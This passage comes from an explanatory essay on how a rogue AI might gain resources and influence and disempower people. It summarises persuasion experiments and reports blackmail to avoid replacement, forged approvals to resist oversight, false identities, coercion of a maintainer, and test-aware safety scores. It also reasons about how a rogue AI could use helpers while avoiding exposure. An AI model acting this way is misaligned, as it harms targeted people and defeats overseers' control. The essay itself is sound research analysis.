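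The breach is therefore strong evidence that current systems can carry out much of the first stage, but weak evidence that they have any plan for the second. Even without such a plan, the behaviour is concerning because OpenAI's training may have encouraged it. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and that some were rewarded for it. If training strengthens a habit of taking whatever is useful, agents would have more opportunities to act on it during longer tasks.

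Resources can also pile up without any agent planning to save them. On 19 July, in a separate test, another OpenAI model came across signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to make itself an administrator credential.

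## Influence through opinion

An administrator credential lets an AI system control machines, but a rogue AI would also need people, at least until robots can run power stations and chip factories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes this point. Its account is the closest match to the three-stage model, with the same stages in the same order.

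An AI could try to shift the opinions of millions of people or win over the few who hold power. The large experiments have recruited ordinary people, so researchers know much more about the opinions of the public than about those of leaders.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion means giving people reasons or information that may change what they think or do. In the freight example, the port official might drop her objection after seeing accurate figures that show ships unloading faster. Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that people can inspect such reasons and reject them. Deception means getting someone to believe something false, for instance by falsely telling the official that experienced dispatchers check every schedule. Manipulation shapes a decision in ways the person doesn't notice, and it can use true information.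 For example, the scheduling firm could wait until late at night during a strike, when the official is tired and afraid of blame, to send her real photographs of empty shelves.

These definitions largely follow *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which treats coercion, which works through threats, separately. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on AI systems that exploit people's biases and emotional weaknesses. It describes an experiment in which 233 people made decisions about matters such as purchases and personal conflicts, and concludes that people are susceptible to such manipulation.

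Some writers use "persuasion" for all of this and more. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) includes deception, capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new religions. A chatbot that wins arguments with strangers may be poor at most of these. Linch places today's systems within the human range overall, but argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that superhuman manipulation is a key ability in many of the earliest routes to AI takeover.

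### Experiments with chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Chats were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same kind of model.

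Conversations with an AI can shift views about candidates, which might be harder to change than views about policies. Before national elections in 2024 and 2025, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to chat with an AI that supported a leading candidate. Simon reports that the chats changed preferences more than traditional video adverts do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the effects at several times those of typical political ads.

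Other researchers compared chatbots with people. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 debate people online, sometimes with personal details about its opponent. Their study was one of several suggesting that a chatbot could be at least as persuasive as an ordinary person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary people.

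Chatbots can also get people to act. In the same series of experiments, an AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, measured against a control group. Participants gave away part of a £1 bonus, so the stakes were low. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a study of 14,779 UK adults, a chat of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%.

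In all these experiments, people had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive chat about basic income.

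The open chat moved attitudes about ten times as far as the eight weeks of covert persuasion did. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the open chat produced a shift of 21 percentage points, while the covert persuasion produced a shift of 1 point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The table gives effects relative to control groups. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's views vary.

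| Experiment | Sample | Persuasion | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 people in the UK | One chat with an AI | 9 to 12 points out of 100 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, attitudes | 2,782 people who answered a follow-up survey | One or more chats with an AI or a person | AI 12.9 points, people 7.3 | AI 1.9 points, people 0.4, after 5 to 10 months |
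| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | 2,888 people | One chat with an AI or a canvasser | AI 21p of a £1 bonus, canvassers 7p | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | 2,566 American voters | Eight weeks of occasional remarks | 0.034 standard deviations | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues, open | 1,406 of the same voters | One chat with an AI | 0.36 standard deviations | Not measured |

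### What makes a model persuasive

The AI systems' main advantage over the debaters seems to be speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The researchers found that the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness across the groups they compared, but they could not tell whether each extra claim adds to the effect or a long list just looks like a strong case.

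The 2025 experiments support the same conclusion. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, so fears of finely targeted propaganda seem exaggerated, at least for a single political chat.

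How a model was trained affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. They also built a program that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. It raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A rogue AI that could run only small models might therefore lose little of its power to persuade.

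Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

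In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

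Both safeguards depend on the developer's control of the model, which a rogue AI may have escaped. An accuracy rule also limits persuasion much less when many true claims support the AI's position, as they would for building more data centres but not for the claim that the moon landing was faked.

### From changed minds to political power

The inference from these results to political power is much weaker than the results themselves, mainly because most people will not sit through the conversation. Velez and colleagues' experiment paid people to use the chatbot and concerned a subject close to everyday worries about work and money. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, and four in ten people in that group never saw it mentioned. The remarks were also weak when they did appear. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had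 more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more.

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterms met the same problem. In one that Tadepalli cites, chatbots texted voters and 1.7% replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If these conversations shifted opinion by 21 points, as the open chat about basic income did, the campaign would gain 36 to 71 votes, provided the shift lasted until polling day.

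Many people would return to their earlier views. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained in the follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later. It outlasted the human persuaders' effect, but the remaining two points are a weak basis for a lasting political movement.

Rivals would also be trying to persuade the same voters. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory. If several parties have equally persuasive systems, their effects may largely cancel out, and whoever can reach more people may have the advantage. A rogue AI could gain from such a contest only if it had better access to the audience or if nobody argued the other side. The latter is plausible for a dull technical rule about computing.

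Opinion must then become policy, but voters rarely decide one issue at a time, and a popular proposal can still fail in committee, go unfunded or be blocked in court. These obstacles make it hard to win new laws by shifting opinion and easier to protect existing ones. An AI that wanted to prevent regulation would need only enough opposition to keep a bill from passing.

### Campaigns outside the laboratory

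Evidence from real campaigns mostly supports the sceptics. According to Tadepalli, American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily, and polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans.

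This is weak evidence about persuasion by chatbots. The Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and polls can miss for many reasons. An AI-generated ad is also a fixed message, while the strongest experimental results come from conversations. The 1.7% reply rate is more informative because it concerns conversations.

Covert operations have not done much better. In its first report on the subject, OpenAI described five that used its models. None had gained traction with a real audience, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI's reports date back to 2024, when models were weaker, and OpenAI could describe only the campaigns it had caught. A more successful operation might have taken more care to avoid notice.

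### Scale, trust and false identities

Those who take the risk more seriously reply that an AI could make up for weak persuasion with volume. The saving per voter looks modest so far. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, the $1.5 billion that hackers stole from Bybit would be enough to persuade 20 to 31 million voters. The number would probably be far lower, because the cost per voter should rise as a campaign runs out of people who are easy to reach.

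A rogue AI could easily reach many people if it were already a popular chatbot. Velez and colleagues note that even small effects could matter in a close election. But users rated their covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, and outside auditors could compare a chatbot's answers over time. A cruder attempt would be easier to spot. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. An AI that had escaped to rented servers would have the opposite problem, because it would have no users to influence.

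Long relationships might make people easier to influence. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI could build trust with someone before starting to manipulate them, and then only nudge them when they are already choosing between two actions. Velez and colleagues saw a somewhat larger effect among people who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their study also covered three months of errands and trip planning, which is a poor substitute for years of advice about a marriage or a career. Nobody has yet run an experiment that would settle the question, and it would be hard to run one ethically.

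An AI system can also use false identities to get around public indifference. It can run many accounts that appear to be separate people who agree with one another, as well as news sites for them to quote. Musulan and colleagues consider such networks the most harmful way of spreading manipulative material. However, the networks still need real people to pay attention, which the operations that replied to their own posts failed to achieve.

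One convincing identity may be more effective than a thousand accounts if it is aimed at the right person. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. Such an applicant has to persuade only an employer, who is already looking to hire.

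### Winning over people in power

Bengio and colleagues argue that superhuman persuasion would matter most where power is heavily concentrated. In a strict hierarchy, an AI only needs to influence the leaders, because they can direct everyone below them. Their example is a dictator who acts in the AI's interest in return for technological or political advantages. Bengio has also argued that autocratic governments, which lack some checks and balances, are more likely to take reckless risks that help a rogue AI.

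A committee can be harder for an AI to win over than a dictator. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one official, independently of the others. It then has a 30% chance with a dictator who decides alone, but only about a 16% chance with a committee of five that decides by majority, and about 0.2% if all five must agree. The AI would also find it harder to keep its plan secret. If it approaches all five, at least one will almost certainly refuse and can warn the others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that every failed attempt at persuasion may reveal part of the plan.

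The 30% is invented, and the experiments are little help in estimating the real figure. Their participants were mostly online volunteers with no stake in the outcome, talking to a stranger. A dictator has advisers, rivals and a strong interest in keeping power, and has usually survived many attempts at manipulation. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, which weakly suggests that knowledge helps. The dictator example is also closer to a bargain than to a change of mind. A ruler might understand exactly what the AI wanted and accept anyway, in which case having something to offer would matter more than persuasive skill.

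However, leaders may be easier to influence than voters. The covert chatbot had limited success because basic income seldom came up, but a minister who uses an AI system to prepare for meetings will ask it about policy every day. The minister will also expect a long answer full of facts, the kind of message that worked best in the experiments. If several ministers rely on the same system, their judgments are no longer independent, so a committee provides less protection.

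The influential person need not be a head of state. AISI's *Incident Report* describes July 2026 tests of AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI later described a model, apparently in the same incident, using social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The agent was trying to solve its assigned challenge, so this is not evidence of a plan for political power. It does show that a current system identified a person whose approval it needed and tried to manipulate them, without needing a public following or elected office.

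### What public opinion would be for

An AI that controlled the right officials would need the public less, but officials in most countries have to worry about voters. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a rogue AI would push for more data centres, lighter regulation of AI, faster progress in robotics and more concentrated power. More data centres would give it more places to run, better robots would make it less dependent on human workers, and concentrated power would leave it with fewer people to win over.

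People already support most of these aims for ordinary commercial reasons. Tadepalli describes hundreds of fake accounts that argued against export controls and for letting the chip company Nvidia sell to China, but he doubts that they changed anyone's mind. A rogue AI could add money and arguments to such a campaign without revealing an unusual goal. Investigators would struggle to distinguish the AI's contribution from normal lobbying, and the policy might have passed without it.

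A divided public could be even more useful to a rogue AI than majority support, and would probably be easier to produce. If a government discovered the AI and considered shutting down the systems it ran on, the AI could spread doubt about whether the report of its discovery was true, whether a rival company had planted the report, or whether the shutdown would do more damage than the AI. It would not have to convince people that it was harmless. In the freight example, the government gave up after two days without food deliveries.

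Two of the main limits on AI persuasion are weaker over such a short period. Changes in attitude that fade over months may last through a week of argument, and people who normally ignore politics would ask their chatbots what was going on. But other AI systems would be answering the same questions, and a warning from one of them could undo the damage if people still trusted it.

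## Influence through bribery, blackmail and hacking

An AI can also gain influence without persuading people. It can bribe or blackmail them into helping, or hack computer systems so that it doesn't need their help. In the freight example, the port official still disagreed with automated scheduling, but she stopped objecting because somebody was blackmailing her with her private messages.

### Why an AI would need helpers

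An AI system without a body can't replace a failed disk, carry a parcel or appear in person at a bank. Robots may eventually take over the physical jobs, but the AI would still need people for the legal ones. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person. A human still has to own the company, hold the bank account and answer a summons.

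An AI can also use a person to get around a technical block. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant inside a fictional version of Anthropic. The assistant found evidence that the company was overstating how well a new model resisted attempts to get past its safeguards. Its managers told it to drop the matter and released the model. The assistant tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

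The assistant then listed its "human allies" in its private reasoning and settled on Jenny, a frightened junior researcher. It sent her a link to the files, told her that other labs were relying on the false claim, and promised her every document it had if she decided to act. It drafted a harmless-looking question, which she posted in a channel where AI assistants could read messages but not post them.

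Another AI system played Jenny, so the simulation can't show whether a real employee would have agreed. The assistant also had a legitimate complaint and warned her about the risk to her career. But under the script, the other characters could never suggest going outside the company, so the idea of using her came from the assistant.

### Hiring people

AI systems already hire staff. Andon Labs gives AI agents real businesses to run, including a café and a shop in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2026), the café's agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. An agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Moneywise reports that one of them, Felix Johnson, told reporters he had been wary because of AI recruitment scams. He did find out that an AI had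 hired him.

Workers on the website RentAHuman often can't find out whether an AI is hiring them. The site opened in February 2026 to let AI agents pay people for physical tasks, and it says more than 776,000 people have signed up. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 job posts visible on one day that month. Software had submitted 99 of them directly, without using the web page, but the site's records listed the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99. One account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." Another, named Clawdia, wanted someone to hand an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time.

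A post submitted by software may still come from a person who wrote the script or told an AI agent what to ask for. Mehta and Deshkumar found bursts of posts less than a minute apart and batches with nearly identical wording. Both patterns suggest automation, but the researchers could not rule out a human operator. Scepticism is sensible because people enjoy pretending to be AI agents. 404 Media found "a huge amount of clearly human activity" on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents.

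RentAHuman also attracted many workers but employed few of them. The median post drew 29 applications, but posters had filled only about 2% of the 12,049 places on offer. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing.

A rogue AI would benefit most from each worker seeing only one task. In one group of seven posts, an automated system asked people to phone a public library and report what they learned, and collected the answers without anyone reading them. Calling a library is harmless, but the same arrangement could establish when a particular engineer was away from work, and the caller would have no reason to suspect anything. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore argues that filters must account for how harmless-looking steps combine. It also warns that researchers need to repeat the RentAHuman study on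 other sites before anyone generalises from it.

Cruder abuse is easier to catch. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the posts, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after reading those posts, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. This kind of abuse is older than AI agents. Earlier studies they cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelancing site, involved activities such as creating fake accounts.

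### Bribery

Bribery differs from hiring because it pays someone to betray a duty to an employer or the public, rather than to do work they are free to sell. For example, paying a courier $25 to photograph a warehouse is hiring, while paying an inspector $25,000 to leave that warehouse off a list is bribery.

There is little evidence that AI systems can bribe people, and none of the cases above involves a bribe. The closest is a RentAHuman post that offered $60 an hour to pose as someone else in job interviews and daily meetings, but Mehta and Deshkumar treat it as the work of a human fraudster. Their study shows that software can do the easy part of bribery, which is finding willing workers and offering them money.

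A bribe has to make up for the risk of getting caught. Suppose an inspector would lose $1 million in future pay and pension if caught, and puts the chance of being caught at 5%. The expected loss is $50,000, so a smaller bribe would be a bad deal even for someone with no conscience and no fear of prison. At RentAHuman's median price of $25, $50,000 would pay for 2,000 ordinary jobs.

Neither party to a bribe can go to court if the other cheats. A bribed inspector might keep the money and do nothing, or suspect that an anonymous stranger offering cryptocurrency is a police officer. 80,000 Hours notes that an AI could promise future wealth or power, truthfully or not, instead of paying immediately. This would save money but give the inspector less reason to trust the AI, unless it had already made someone rich.

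A rogue AI might therefore avoid bribery when it could. Consulting fees, donations and well-paid jobs for former officials can buy some of the same loyalty, often legally. The freight company's copies hired lobbyists, who could work openly and had no crime to confess.

### The blackmail experiments

Researchers have studied blackmail much more directly. In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its response and left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair.

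Anthropic then ran tests of this kind on 16 models from several developers. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan calls 79% the lowest rate, but the chart from Anthropic's report that the programmer Willison reproduces covers only five of the 16 models. In a more extreme scenario, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most models cancelled it when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

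The researchers acknowledged that they built the scenario to produce blackmail. They called the emergency-alert version "extremely contrived" and noted that real workplaces usually offer other ways out. A real assistant could complain to a manager or ask for the decision to be reviewed. The 96% figure is therefore almost no evidence of how often an AI system would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

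The objection is less effective against the narrower conclusion that, in Carlsmith's terms, these models' inhibition was too weak to stop them from resorting to blackmail when the alternative was failure, even though nobody had instructed them to do it. That matters for the three-stage sketch because a rogue AI facing shutdown might have few other options. However, the experiment measured only whether a model would make the threat, not whether the threat would work. A real engineer might have confessed to the affair, called the police or switched the model off anyway.

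Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail in this test. Anthropic concluded that earlier models learned the behaviour mostly from their initial training on text, and that the safety training that followed, largely on ordinary chats, had failed to remove it.

In experiments on fixing this, training on examples of a model declining similar temptations cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's ethical reasoning to those examples cut the rate to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. These conversations differed greatly from the test, so it is less likely that the model had merely learned how to pass it.

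But a perfect score can also mean that the model recognised the test. Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic wrote in its report on the model, which Willison quotes, that it did not trust these results to predict behaviour in a real emergency. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from awareness of the test, although 7% is still far below Opus 4's 96%. Suppressing part of a model's internal activity may also have other effects, so the 7% is a rough estimate at best.

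### Threats against real people

The closest thing to a real case came in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the popular charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Lynch and colleagues consider the post an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing the decision.

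The attempt was clumsy, because a blackmailer has power only until the secret is out, and this agent published first. The damage still spread beyond the original post. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars Technica covered the story with an invented quotation, apparently produced by another AI system. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and described the project as a social experiment. Operators write their agents' instructions, so the instructions, as well as the model, may have contributed to the attack.

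In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests, an agent trying to get an open-source project to accept malicious code created several false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, according to the institute's statement in Alspach (2026), *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*. No one had told it to deceive people. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across the tests, 17 by an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by one using GPT-5.6 Sol, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports. All 19 failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

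The test conditions explain part of this. The institute had switched off some of the models' cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it had not explicitly told them what not to do there. A missing rule is still a weak excuse for harassing a stranger with fake accounts. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had not expected behaviour this severe.

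### What hacking can provide

A successful break-in can give an AI secrets to use against people, money to pay them, or control of a system that would otherwise need their cooperation. Forging a person's approval can also remove the need to bribe them for it. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was working as a cybersecurity agent when it learned that a review might restrict its autonomy. It put unauthorised security measures in place and forged its manager's name as the approver.

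Human hackers have already caused serious damage. 80,000 Hours mentions the Stuxnet virus, which destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges that were not connected to the internet, and a Russian attack that caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2016. Both were sabotage, however, which is easier than control. A hacker can stop a port with one bad command, but to run it for years in someone else's interest, the hacker has to keep access while engineers replace equipment, change passwords and investigate malfunctioning cranes.

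AI systems now do much of this work for human hackers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude also sometimes reported login details that didn't work. People chose the targets, so the campaign is evidence of what an AI system can do when directed to attack, but it provides little evidence about whether one would choose to.

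In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure that the model was better in practice at finding flaws. A model that is better at exploiting known flaws is most dangerous to the many organisations that are slow to install updates.

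### Defenders have the same models

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Defenders have some natural advantages. They can examine their own code before they release it, and they can run the best models openly on as many computers as they can afford. An escaped system running on a few rented chips might have to use a much weaker model.

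Software flaws can remain unfixed after they are found, though. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, a November 2026 article in Infosecurity Magazine, describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, about 4% had a fix. Volunteers maintain a lot of important software, and an AI can write reports much faster than they can deal with them.

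Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* cites VulnCheck figures showing that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. The typical flaw was therefore no more likely to be exploited than before, but the number exploited would have roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. These figures also leave out attacks that nobody has noticed, which are the ones a careful rogue AI would aim for.

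### Combining the methods

These methods can support one another. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that an AI that has hacked the systems monitoring it can more easily deceive the people who rely on them.

An AI may not have to steal the secrets it uses for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 learned about the affair from emails the researchers had allowed it to read. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. Companies increasingly give AI agents access to inboxes and shared files because the agents are not much use without it. An assistant that had read everyone's messages for three years would know who was vulnerable without hacking anything.

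Blackmail depends on the victim believing that complying will keep the secret safe, and better hacking can't make that more believable. A blackmailer can always keep a copy, and an AI running on several servers could hardly prove that it had deleted every one. A victim who expects endless demands may decide to confess. If the port official had revealed her embarrassing secret, the disclosure itself would have done the freight system little harm compared with a police investigation into where her messages had gone.

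Discovering one method can also expose the others. If a bribed technician confesses, investigators may trace the payment to an account and find everyone else it paid. They might then suspect that a break-in they would otherwise have treated as ordinary crime was part of a larger operation.

### How helpers raise the risk of exposure

Suppose that each helper has the same chance *q* of exposing the scheme in a given year, whether by confessing, boasting or making a mistake, and that helpers act independently. With *n* helpers, the chance that the scheme stays secret for the year is

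(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q* is 5%, a scheme with 14 helpers is slightly more likely than not to be exposed within a year. The table uses invented exposure rates to illustrate how much this risk depends on the kind of helper.

| Kind of helper | Chance that each exposes the scheme in a year | Secret with 1 helper | With 5 | With 20 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired worker who suspects nothing | 0.5% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
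| Bribed insider | 5% | 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Blackmail victim | 20% | 80% | 33% | 1% | Almost 0% |

On these numbers, employing a hundred unsuspecting workers for a year would be about as risky for a rogue AI as bribing ten insiders. The AI would have good reason to hire people whenever it could, bribe only the few whose access it could not get otherwise, and use blackmail very rarely. The blackmail figure is the most doubtful because victims have the strongest motive to see the blackmailer caught but also the most to lose by speaking up, and many might stay silent for years.

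Helpers who share its aim may be safer still for the AI. Jenny took no money and received no threats, and she thought she was doing the right thing. Someone like her has little reason to feel cheated later, unless they learn that the AI misled them about what their help was for.

The formula counts any exposure as the end of the conspiracy, which understates the AI's chances. A courier who goes to the police can describe only one parcel and one payment. An AI can also fill most of the jobs in a conspiracy with copies of itself, so it needs people only for tasks that require a body, a signature or inside access. This leaves far fewer people who might talk than in a human criminal organisation of the same size.

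The assumption that each helper's exposure is independent of the others' is too optimistic for the AI. One well-publicised arrest could make thousands of people wonder about an employer they have never met, and banks and job sites would start looking for the same pattern. Payments also link helpers who have never heard of one another. A scheme that had gone undetected for two years could therefore be exposed within a week.

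Publicly exposing what an AI is doing stops it only if somebody responds. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh was public immediately, but the agent's operator left the agent running for six more days. The operator had also been switching it between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

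## What human disempowerment would require

Humanity could still govern itself even if an AI system bribed inspectors, blackmailed officials and ran a port on forged approvals. Organised crime has long done most of these things. In the third stage of the model, people lose effective control over their future, which writers define in several different ways.

### Power over people and power to do things

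In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get people to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, such as curing a disease or building a bridge. Illegitimate power over someone always disempowers that person, but people can gain power-to without taking anything from anyone. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich, but her patients gain too.

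Instrumental convergence suggests that AI systems will gain power, but this alone doesn't mean that humans will lose it. Instrumental convergence concerns power-to, since money and computing power help with almost any goal, and only power-over comes at someone's expense by definition. An argument for human disempowerment must also show that AI systems would gain power over people, or that the way they gained or used their other powers would leave people with less power.

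Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose out. Domination means an AI has illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach who trains a willing team for its own good has power over the players but doesn't dominate them. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good everyday lives, perhaps because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means humanity has no say in where civilisation goes, either through elections or through the whims of a human dictator. The model's third stage is essentially disenfranchisement, which could happen even to people who have enough to eat.

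### A rich AI and a power grid

Suppose an AI system obeys every law and grows rich by inventing things people want to buy. It starts with 0.1% of the world's wealth. Its wealth grows by 20% a year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. After about 45 years, the AI owns half of the world's wealth, and everyone else is nearly four times as rich as before.

Nobody in this example has lost the means to live well. It is less clear whether the AI dominates its employees. On one view that Bales discusses, power over people is domination unless whoever holds it uses it for those people's benefit. The AI would then dominate its employees, because it pays them wages for its own purposes. On another view, it does not dominate them, because they do benefit.

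Whether the AI's wealth disenfranchises people depends on what it buys. If legislatures can still tax the AI or break up its holdings, people remain in control, however rich it is. The AI would also need people to legally own its property, and they could refuse to cooperate. But the AI could lobby legally, and its obedience to the law protects people only while they control lawmaking.

Suppose an AI system runs a country's power grid and has never caused a blackout. Electricity is cheap and people can do more than before, yet the system could cut off power to any city. Bales, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, counts this ability as domination if it is illegitimate, even when the AI never uses it. Human grid operators have a similar ability, but their colleagues can disobey them and courts can jail them.

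The AI's power therefore depends largely on whether engineers could run the grid by hand if it refused an instruction. It would have little power over anyone if they could take over within an hour, but if nobody remembered how, it would have power over the whole country without having made any threats. Even then, humanity would lose its say over civilisation only if the AI used that power to settle much wider questions in many countries.

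Bales thinks an AI is much more likely to do this if its goals have a broad scope. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might treat even minor human interference as a setback.

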